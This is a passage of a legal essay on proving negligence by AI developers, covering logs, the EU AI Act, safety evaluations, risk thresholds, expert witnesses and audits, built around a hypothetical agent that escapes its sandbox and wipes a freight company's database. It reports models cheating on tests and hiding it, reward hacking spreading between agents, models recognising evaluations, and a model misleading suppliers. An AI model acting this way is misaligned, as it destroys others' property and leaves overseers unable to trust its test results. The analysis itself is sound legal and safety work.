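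A developer that hands over its own log in discovery will find it hard to argue that the log is fake. The freight company's server records are easier to challenge, because an intruder who could wipe a database could perhaps also alter the login history. If the server records match the developer's log, there is much less reason to doubt them.

An authenticated log may still be incomplete, and the monitoring software may not have flagged the right things. The log can also be challenged under the rule against hearsay, which restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true. Courts generally hold that a record a machine makes by itself is not hearsay, because no person made a statement. A user's prompt is a person's statement, but if a user typed "your agent is attacking my server", the claimant could still offer the message to prove that the developer received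 a warning. An engineer's note on an alert is usually admissible against the developer as a statement by its own employee.

Proposed Rule 707 would apply to machine output that amounts to expert opinion. In the wording quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, a party offering such output without an expert witness would have to meet the reliability requirements of Rule 702, which governs expert testimony. The party would have to show, for example, that reliable methods produced the output from sufficient data. The rule would not cover basic scientific instruments.

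The rule should not affect a plain log entry recording a delete command at 15:22, because the entry is not an opinion. If the freight company has an AI system read ten million log entries and offers in evidence the system's conclusion that the agent wiped the database, the rule would apply if no expert presented that conclusion, because it is the sort of judgment an expert would normally give. A classifier's score could raise the same issue if the claimant used it to prove that a conversation was dangerous, but not if the claimant used it only to show that the developer received an alert.

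Rule 707 is not in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts its earliest possible start more than three years away. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. After the comment period, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it. The committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026, and the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The delay probably matters little for claims against developers, since a claimant with a complicated log would want an expert to explain it anyway.

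### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

US courts generally act on lost records only if a company should have expected a lawsuit. The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs whether or not anyone is likely to sue. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and let the companies involved monitor how the system operates. Under Articles 19 and 26, the system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

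These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

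The logging duties do not apply to general-purpose models in themselves. Developers of those models have had separate duties since August 2025, including technical documentation. They must also track and report serious incidents for models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. An incident report could help a victim, but it does not record every tool call. If a company builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk hiring tool, the logging duty falls on the tool's provider, which may not be the model's developer and may hold only part of the record.

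The logging duties would not cover the agent in the running example, because the developer was testing it internally and had not put a high-risk system on the market. Even if the duties did apply, six months might be too short. If a victim needed eight months to trace the attack, the developer could already have lawfully deleted the log, unless it had reason to expect a claim.

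## Safety evaluations as evidence of care or recklessness

Developers run many of their safety evaluations before release, whereas logs record what a model did once it was in use. Evaluations are therefore better evidence than logs of whether a developer took reasonable care, but the same result can often help either side.

| Result | What the claimant will argue | What the developer will argue |
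|---|---|---|
| The model passed | The test was too small or too easy to justify going ahead | It looked for the danger and found nothing |
| The model failed, and the developer released it unchanged | Staff knew of the danger and ignored it | The failures were rare, and other safeguards covered them |
| The model failed, then passed after more training | The developer taught the model to pass that one test | It found the problem and fixed it |
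| Nobody ran the test | A prudent developer would have run it | Nobody else ran it either, and it looks obvious only now |

If a developer releases a model unchanged after it fails a safety test, the failure can prove that the developer was aware of a risk. For recklessness, the risk must also have been substantial and unjustified. The failure alone can't prove that. If it could, every release would be reckless, because every frontier model fails some of the time. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker puts the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical weapons misuse at 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

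Whether a safety evaluation is evidence of care or recklessness depends largely on what the developer did after seeing the result. Suppose its AI agent escapes from the sandbox in two of 200 practice runs. If a manager reads the result and schedules 500 more runs on the same network, she should expect about five more escapes, and a jury could easily call that reckless. If she first disconnects the network from the internet, the same report becomes evidence of care.

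A missing test is evidence of negligence only if a prudent developer would have run it. To show this, the claimant can point to what the industry already knew. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five cheated and most would not admit it. A developer that had read this would struggle to explain why it never checked its own agent for cheating.

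The claimant can also point to what rivals do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from agents that they use internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims. The pilot shows that a developer can allow outside review, though one voluntary pilot hardly makes it standard practice.

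### What a clean result can prove

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent trials and the model fails in none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^1000.

If a model completes 1,000 test trials without a failure, a statistician would say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 0.3 percent, because a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing every trial. (This limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.) Ten million similar conversations could then include up to about 30,000 failures. To lower that limit to ten failures, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

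The figure of 30,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero, but a claimant's lawyer will be tempted to present it as a forecast. A civil jury needs much less than 95 percent confidence. If every possible failure rate seemed equally likely before the test, a clean result leaves an even chance that the true rate is below about 0.07 percent, or 7,000 failures in ten million conversations, which is still a lot if each one could kill somebody.

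Whether a clean result justified going ahead depends on how many times the developer planned to run the model and how much harm a failure would do. Suppose an escape would cause $600,000 of damage, as it did to the freight company. At a failure rate of 0.3 percent, the expected harm is $1,800 for one run and $180,000 for 100 runs. A $30,000 security check that would prevent any escape looks excessive before a single run, but skipping it before 100 runs looks careless. The same test result can therefore support a small internal trial but not a release to millions of people.

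A clean result is also weak evidence unless the developer discloses every attempt at the test. A model that fails 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 trials without a failure. If the developer repeats the whole test five times, the chance of at least one clean result rises to 90 percent. The claimant should request the results of all five attempts in discovery, along with any changes the developer made between them.

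### When the test differs from real use

These calculations assume that the trials resemble real use, and small differences can matter a great deal. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability", and the model secretly used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition saying that the test was of the model's own thinking, it used the program in none of five attempts. Five attempts without cheating would, on their own, be consistent with a failure rate as high as 45 percent, but the drop from 20 out of 20 is far too large to be due to chance. A developer whose test instructions are clearer than its customers' could therefore honestly report a much lower rate of cheating than its customers will see.

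Testing agents one at a time can be misleading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. If a developer tests single agents and then runs them in teams, the agents' failures will not be independent, so a thousand trials of lone agents without a failure are poor evidence about the team.

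Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

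A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it otherwise would. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognise tests, the model misbehaved more often in some of them, according to its September 2025 system card. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) raised the concern that awareness of being tested might have weakened the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends.

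Finally, a clean result is weak evidence if failures could have gone unnoticed. Developers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot cheating, but Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable. Efroni plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can automatically detect when a model uses one.

The table shows how far two of these problems could weaken the clean result from 1,000 trials.

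| Assumption | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in ten million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Every trial resembles real use, and reviewers catch every failure | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| Reviewers miss half of the failures | 0.6% | 60,000 |
| The model recognises 80 percent of the tests and always behaves well in those | 1.5% | 150,000 |

The last row assumes the model never mistakes a real conversation for a test. Nobody can yet measure test recognition accurately enough to choose the right row, so experts could easily disagree.

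Fault depends mainly on what the developer knew about the weaknesses in its safety evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A claimant could argue from this that Anthropic knew its clean results might be misleading. Anthropic could answer that a careless company would not have looked for the problem or published it. Both arguments are fair, and a jury would probably want to know what the company did about the limitation after writing it down.

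A safeguard that passes its test may still not cover all real use. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report of the same name, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months. A classifier's perfect test score is not evidence about conversations it never scanned.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

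A developer can make its evaluations more convincing by letting an outsider review them. In October 2026 METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

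If one of those models caused harm, Anthropic's lawyer would emphasise that outside specialists had looked at the evidence and agreed with the company. She could add that the reviewers saw only the internal version of the risk report and called their own work "relatively lightweight", so Anthropic's files might contain information missing from the report.

The claimant's lawyer would emphasise the reason for METR's conclusion. If the models were safe mainly because they weren't very capable, the conclusion does not apply to more capable ones, and a developer that relied on it for a later release would be careless. The lawyer would also ask for the examples Anthropic withheld from the public version, because they led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

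The burden of proof determines which side METR's review helps more. A claimant who must prove that the risk was unreasonably high gets little help from reviewers who thought it was probably low. If the developer had to prove that its model was safe, the review would hurt its case, because METR found that the report had not shown this with confidence.

Earlier criticism can help a claimant prove notice. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an argument in Anthropic's February risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR again agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". After that review, Anthropic could hardly claim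 it believed a similar survey would be sufficient evidence. The criticism would help the victim of an escaped agent much less, since it concerned a different danger.

Either side might attack METR's independence. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review, although METR reports that the company removed nothing and that no conclusion changed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. This attack would hurt Anthropic more than the claimant, because jurors who believe METR is too friendly will discount its reassurance but may take its criticism more seriously.

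### Whether a rival's score shows that a safer design was feasible

A comparison between models seems to give claimants a ready example when they need to show a reasonable alternative design. Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. In one example, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The same thing happened to the freight company on a larger scale. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

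This is good evidence that a low rate of cheating is possible. But a claimant has to identify a design, which the test does not do because it measures only behaviour. xAI could reply that OpenAI's training methods are secret and that it could not have copied them. It could also argue that reducing cheating would have made its model slower or less useful, and the tracker's cheating scores cannot show whether that is true.

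Two models from the same developer make a better comparison than models from different developers because a developer knows its own methods. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. Anthropic evidently learned how to build a model that cheats less. A person harmed by Opus 5 would still have to prove that Anthropic could have built such a model when it released Opus 5, which would require internal records.

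Smaller differences between models prove very little. Gray Swan repeats each version of a scenario five times, but runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, so the evidence is weaker than the total number of runs suggests. Its confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. A jury could safely rely on the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7, but not on the one between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0 percent.

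The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, according to Faisal. Opus 5.5 did well on tests for cheating, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how it invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms while running a simulated vending-machine business. A claimant therefore needs a test close to the behaviour that caused the harm. The developer will also point out that Gray Swan keeps its test questions private and sells evaluations to AI companies. Gray Swan has good reason to keep the questions out of training data, but the secrecy makes the scores harder for an opponent to check.

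The evaluation scores may be more useful as proof of notice. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that such cheating is a warning of worse behaviour when more is at stake. A developer that sees its model cheat in half of all runs, and then gives it access to other people's computers, can no longer claim that it had no warning of the risk.

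### Withholding a model

A developer can also avoid the risks of a release by holding the model back. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

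A claimant suing another developer could cite OpenAI's decision to delay to answer the argument that competition makes delay impossible. OpenAI faces the same competition, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison, although this doesn't prove that the delay made it safer.

The decision is good evidence that a developer can withhold a model, but much weaker evidence that a reasonable developer must do so. A court would also have to consider what users lose by waiting and how bad the test results were, and a single withheld model cannot establish how many failures are too many. The decision could cause more difficulty for OpenAI than for other developers, because if OpenAI later released a model with similar results, a claimant would ask why it had dropped its own standard.

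Withholding the model from customers would not have helped the freight company, since the agent escaped during an internal test. Slowing internal work is a more relevant precaution. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, to improve safety after the recent incidents. The rule against using later repairs to prove negligence could keep this evidence out of a case about those incidents, but it would not apply if another agent escaped after the slowdown.

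### Whether a court could tell that a threshold had been crossed

*Catastrophic Liability* argues that a voluntary safety framework can count as evidence of reasonable practice in a negligence case, even where no law like California's SB 53 makes such frameworks binding. Whether the framework is voluntary or binding, the claimant may have to prove that a model crossed one of its thresholds.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes its "High" threshold for hacking in words. A model reaches it by removing existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

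The agent in the running example seems to have automated a whole operation, but if this framework applied, the developer could argue that the freight company's security was poor and its servers were not a reasonably hardened target. The victim would then have to defend its own security to prove that the agent was dangerous enough. The developer could also argue that one successful break-in does not show that the agent could carry out attacks at scale. A court could recognise a clear case, such as an agent that broke into dozens of well-defended companies, but a borderline case would become a dispute between experts.

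Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy set a numerical threshold for models that speed up AI research. Models would cross it if they caused as much progress in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. According to its August 2026 risk report, the company has since updated that threshold and the one for new biological and chemical weapons. A claimant would first have to establish which version applied on the day in question.

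A numerical threshold is not necessarily easier to prove. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year. The doubling in the 2025 policy is relative to the average pace for 2018 to 2024, so the reported increase may not meet it. If last year's pace was 80 percent of that average, twice that pace would be only 1.6 times the average. Extra staff and computing power can also speed up progress, so the claimant would have to work out how much of the acceleration came from the models.

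METR has tried to answer a similar question with far more access than most claimants would get. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A claimant with only that opinion would fail to prove that the models had crossed the threshold, because "plausible" falls short of "more likely than not".

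In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A judge could let a claimant's experts see that evidence under a protective order. But METR also found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so access might not help the claimant prove fault.

Cotra thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are currently "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it. This would also give claimants more evidence before discovery begins.

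A developer could make a threshold more precise by tying it to a test, such as by promising not to run an agent that escapes its sandbox in more than one in 1,000 trials. A jury could then count the escapes to decide whether the developer had broken its promise. But tests become less useful as models improve. According to the security blog's commentary, Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. A threshold tied to a test can therefore become useless within a year or so, though a vaguer one that lasts longer is harder to enforce.

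Proving that a model crossed a threshold does little for a claimant if the framework doesn't require the developer to respond. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's current policy drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Calvin also objects that the company's separate "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal use. If he is right, that framework would offer little help to someone harmed by a model that escaped during an internal test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. The company may well need flexibility, since nobody knows which tests will matter next year, but a claimant cannot use a framework to fault the developer for a choice that the framework leaves open.

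Developers could keep some flexibility by promising to act when they can no longer rule a danger out. Anthropic acted on this basis in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model had crossed the relevant weapons threshold. If such a promise were binding, the dispute would be about whether the company's written analysis was good enough to rule the danger out, which is almost exactly the question METR's reviews address. An attorney general would not have to prove what the model could do.

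## Expert witnesses and the standard of reasonable practice

Most jurors cannot judge alone whether a developer's safety analysis was good enough, or what a more careful company would have done. An ordinary witness mostly describes what she saw or did, but an expert may give an opinion. According to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the manual federal judges consult on scientific evidence, the usual test for using an expert is whether an untrained person could decide the point sensibly without one.

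Suppose the freight company argues that the developer should have linked its monitoring software, which flagged the escape 49 minutes before the deletion, to an automatic shut-off. The company needs expert testimony that a shut-off would have ended the run in time, which helps prove causation, and that a careful developer would have installed one, which helps prove breach.

### How judges screen experts

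If the developer objects to the expert, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 makes the judge decide whether the jury may hear her. She must be qualified by experience or education, and the freight company must show that, more likely than not,

- her specialised knowledge will help the jury
- she has enough facts or data
- her methods are reliable
- her opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

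A December 2023 amendment wrote this burden of proof into the rule's text. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024) explains that many courts had let juries weigh gaps in an expert's data when they should have excluded the testimony. The drafting committee also reworded the rule's last condition to stop experts from claiming more than their methods support. Capra, the committee's reporter, had drafted an outright ban on overstatement, but members feared disputes over single words such as "definitely".

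Federal courts often judge whether an expert's method is reliable using five factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which families blamed an anti-nausea drug for birth defects. No single factor is decisive. The table applies the factors to the opinion about the shut-off and to a more ambitious opinion that the freight company might be tempted to offer.

| *Daubert* factor | "A shut-off would have stopped the agent" | "Different training would have kept the agent in the sandbox" |
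|---|---|---|
| Testing | The expert can rerun the agent with a shut-off | She would have to train another version, at great expense |
| Peer review and publication | Long literature on network security | Recent papers, mostly about other models |
| Error rate | She can measure it in the reruns | Hard to estimate for a model that nobody has trained |
| Standards and controls | She can copy the original network and log every run | Researchers have no agreed way to make the comparison |
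| General acceptance | Ordinary security teams use similar tools | Researchers disagree about which methods work |

The jury is much more likely to hear the opinion about the shut-off. A claimant who can choose should therefore present an escape as a failure of network security and avoid a dispute about machine learning.

Suppose the expert reruns the test 200 times. The agent reaches the open internet in six runs, and the shut-off stops it each time. From those six runs, she can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the shut-off would fail in no more than 39 percent of escapes. She can say that it would probably have saved the database, which is all a civil claimant needs, but the judge should not let her say that it certainly would have. If she deliberately put the agent on an outside network 60 times and the shut-off worked every time, the limit would fall to about 5 percent, though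 the developer would object that a staged escape differs from a real one.

An expert also needs to test the right model. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), a man blamed industrial chemicals for his lung cancer, and his experts relied partly on a study in which infant mice developed a different cancer. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their testimony because of the "analytical gap" between the studies and the experts' conclusion. An expert who tested a rival's agent instead of the defendant's would invite the same objection.

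Missing data can be just as damaging. In *Stephens v. Union Pacific Railroad* (2019), two experts blamed a man's cancer on asbestos from his father's work clothes without knowing how much asbestos his father was exposed to at work. The railroad won without a trial. The freight company's expert would have a similar problem if she had never seen the sandbox's configuration.

An expert's opinion about what careful developers do will probably rest on experience. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court applied Rule 702 to testimony based on experience as well as to scientific testimony, and required experts to be as rigorous in court as they are at work. If an expert once ran containment tests at an AI company and never asked for a shut-off, the developer's lawyer will ask her why she didn't.

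Judges will have few earlier rulings to guide them. In *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, another chapter of the judges' manual, Baker and Hobart (2025) advise courts to examine each AI system on its own facts and warn that the field will change before their guide is printed. Some state courts, including those in California, Illinois and New York, still apply a different test and admit evidence from a new scientific technique only if scientists generally accept the technique. This could exclude new methods of testing models even if they work well.

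### Custom in an industry of a few companies

An expert can most simply show what care requires by describing what other developers usually do, which lawyers call the custom of the trade. A developer that skips a precaution all its rivals take will look careless, though matching them is not a complete defence.

Judge Learned Hand's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the classic authority on the limits of custom. Two tugs were towing coal barges when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their masters missed forecasts that should have sent them to shelter. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, but Hand still held the tugs liable because a reliable set cost little and a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

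The decision is narrower than that sentence suggests. Some tugs had radios and others did not, so Hand found no settled custom and did not have to reject one. He also had better evidence than a hired expert could give. Four other tows had taken shelter, and the masters who testified had relied partly on the morning forecast. Hand treated these masters as impartial experts because they had acted on their opinion at the time. The freight company would have similar evidence if it could show that rival developers had installed shut-offs before its database disappeared.

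Custom among frontier developers is little more than the choices of a handful of companies. If two out of five use shut-offs, the defendant can truthfully say that most of its industry does not. But the defendant is one of the three that do not, so its own carelessness is part of the custom it relies on. Developers also share a reason to adopt safeguards slowly, because the first to adopt one gives claimants evidence against the others, and against itself if it ever drops the safeguard. Much of what developers do is secret, so the freight company might have to subpoena the defendant's competitors, who would resist.

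An expert arguing that the whole industry lags can cite *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which found that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It attributes these incidents to a gap between the best available methods and those developers use. This is useful background, but the expert would still have to show that an existing method could have prevented the particular incident before the court.

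### Written standards

Written standards are easier to present to a jury than competitors' practices. The main candidates vary widely in how much they require of a developer.

| Document | How specific it is | Who has adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, safety and security chapter (2025) | Fairly specific: measurable risk levels, outside evaluation in most cases, and deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents | Signed by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, among others; Meta refused |
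| AI Risk Management Framework (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Vague: broad principles, with metrics and thresholds left to each organisation | Voluntary, with no list of signatories |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard for managing AI | Specific about management, such as risk assessments and internal audits, but not about how safe a model must be | Auditors have certified Anthropic and the cloud businesses of Google and Amazon |
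| Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Technical advice on subjects such as risk thresholds, which members adapt for themselves | Members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI |

The EU code is probably the most useful to a claimant. An American court would not automatically treat a breach as negligence, but a developer that signed the code would struggle to argue that its requirements are impractical. Meta could say it never agreed to them, but the claimant could answer, following Hand, that Meta's rivals did. An ISO certificate helps the developer more than the claimant, because it shows the company has a system for managing risk but not whether the system worked.

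None of these documents would settle whether the developer needed an automatic shut-off. They mostly contain instructions for companies to assess and reduce their risks, and the expert has to explain what those instructions mean for one test on one network.

Surveys of specialists have the same weakness. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. On average, 98 percent agreed that leading developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, allow outside audits, restrict unsafe uses and have people try to break their models' safeguards. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts, who favoured outside audits, risk assessments before release and sharing information about incidents.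 These answers would help a case against a developer that had taken none of these steps, but they don't establish how many tests are enough. Both surveys also predate the recent escapes.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) is more relevant to the freight company's case, though it is a list its authors agreed on, not a survey. It recommends that by the time agents automate most of a developer's research, the developer have robust tools to detect internal agents that seriously misuse computing power. The freight company could cite this as a warning about internal use. The developer could cite the paper's estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, and its publication date of April 2025, to argue that it had too little time.

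### Whether software has a standard of care

Choi doubts that this material adds up to a workable standard. He observes that after decades of attempts to define reasonable software development, rival camps still disagree, and little evidence shows that any approach is safer than another. He also notes that NIST, in its framework, admits the field lacks consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods". Without an agreed way to measure a risk, experts are unlikely to agree on how much of it is reasonable.

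Choi still favours negligence, but suggests that courts might hold AI developers to customary care, the standard for doctors and lawyers. A doctor who follows a recognised school of practice is not liable merely because most doctors would have done something else. Choi argues that this standard would leave room for different methods while they are changing fast. It would also make developers explain their customs in court, and obviously unacceptable practices would still count as careless.

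Customary care suits medicine better than frontier AI. Thousands of doctors follow each school of practice, and most of them gain nothing from a colleague's shortcut. Among five AI companies, one company's habits might count as a school. The rule would then protect an industry that was careless as a whole, which is the result Hand refused to accept. But Choi points out that frontier developers are few and use similar techniques, so they could agree on methods more easily than software engineers in general.

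Courts already decide whether surgeons and drug companies took reasonable care, usually after hearing experts who disagree. A jury only has to decide whether the company acted unreasonably, not identify the best way to build a model. Choi's doubts therefore seem strongest when a claim concerns how a developer trained its model. They matter much less to the freight company's claim that a dangerous program could reach the internet and nobody was watching it.

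### Auditors and court-appointed experts

Each side normally hires and pays its own expert, and jurors know it. An outside auditor might be more convincing. Of the three states with frontier safety laws, only Illinois requires audits, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. But the payment must not depend on the results, and the auditor must have no other financial interest in the developer, according to McDermott's law firm summary, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor must have access to the unredacted material it reasonably needs.

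These rules reduce the conflict of interest but do not remove it, because an auditor that writes a harsh report can lose next year's contract. The auditor also reports only on whether the developer substantially complied with the Illinois law and on any material deviations. The report could therefore be excellent evidence of a broken promise, but it would be weaker evidence of negligence, since a developer can comply fully with a framework that requires too little. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward, which gives most claimants time to ask for it.

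Federal policy moves faster but requires less. Six companies that signed the White House accord in September (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The promise is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company could keep it by signing a contract on the last day, and a claimant might wait a long time for any findings.

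No agreed standard defines a rigorous AI audit, as Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Either the developer or the claimant could therefore use *Daubert* to challenge an audit that hurts its case. Two people in the audit business want stricter rules for auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that such rules would protect careful auditors from careless competitors who undercut them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, fairly asks who audits the auditors, though she has a commercial interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI assessments and issued Anthropic's ISO certificate.

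Some developers have gone beyond ordinary audits. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

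Working closely with a developer makes evaluators better-informed witnesses, but can make them less independent. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that seating auditors among a company's staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement strongly interested in AI risk. A developer could use those ties to suggest that a witness is biased against AI companies.

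A judge who trusts neither side's witnesses can appoint an expert under Federal Rule of Evidence 706. Both sides can question that expert before and during the trial, and in most civil cases the judge decides how they split the cost. Judges seldom do this. In a Federal Judicial Center survey in the early 1990s, about one federal trial judge in five had ever appointed an expert. The expense would be hard to justify in the freight company's $600,000 case, but easier to justify when many claimants need the same question answered. In the federal litigation over silicone breast implants, the judge appointed a panel of four scientists in 1996 to review evidence that affected thousands of claims. A similar panel could help in the 33 coordinated ChatGPT suits in San Francisco, if the judge could find experts who have never worked for an AI company.

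### Examining the model

Any expert witness needs access to the model. A protective order can let her run the escaped version on the developer's computers, but forbid her to copy its weights or discuss her findings outside the case. The developer may object to her if she has worked for a competitor, as many qualified experts have.

An expert who works on the opponent's machines risks losing her work. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI provided virtual machines on which the plaintiffs' experts could search its training data. In November 2024 the plaintiffs told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the experts' saved work on one of the machines, apparently by accident. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the plaintiffs had requested. A court order can reduce such disputes by letting the expert keep her own copy of her results.

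Expert witnesses need more than access to files. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none. He argues that auditors mainly need to talk to people. A claimant's expert usually cannot interview the developer's engineers, but she can write questions for the claimant's lawyer to ask when they testify under oath.

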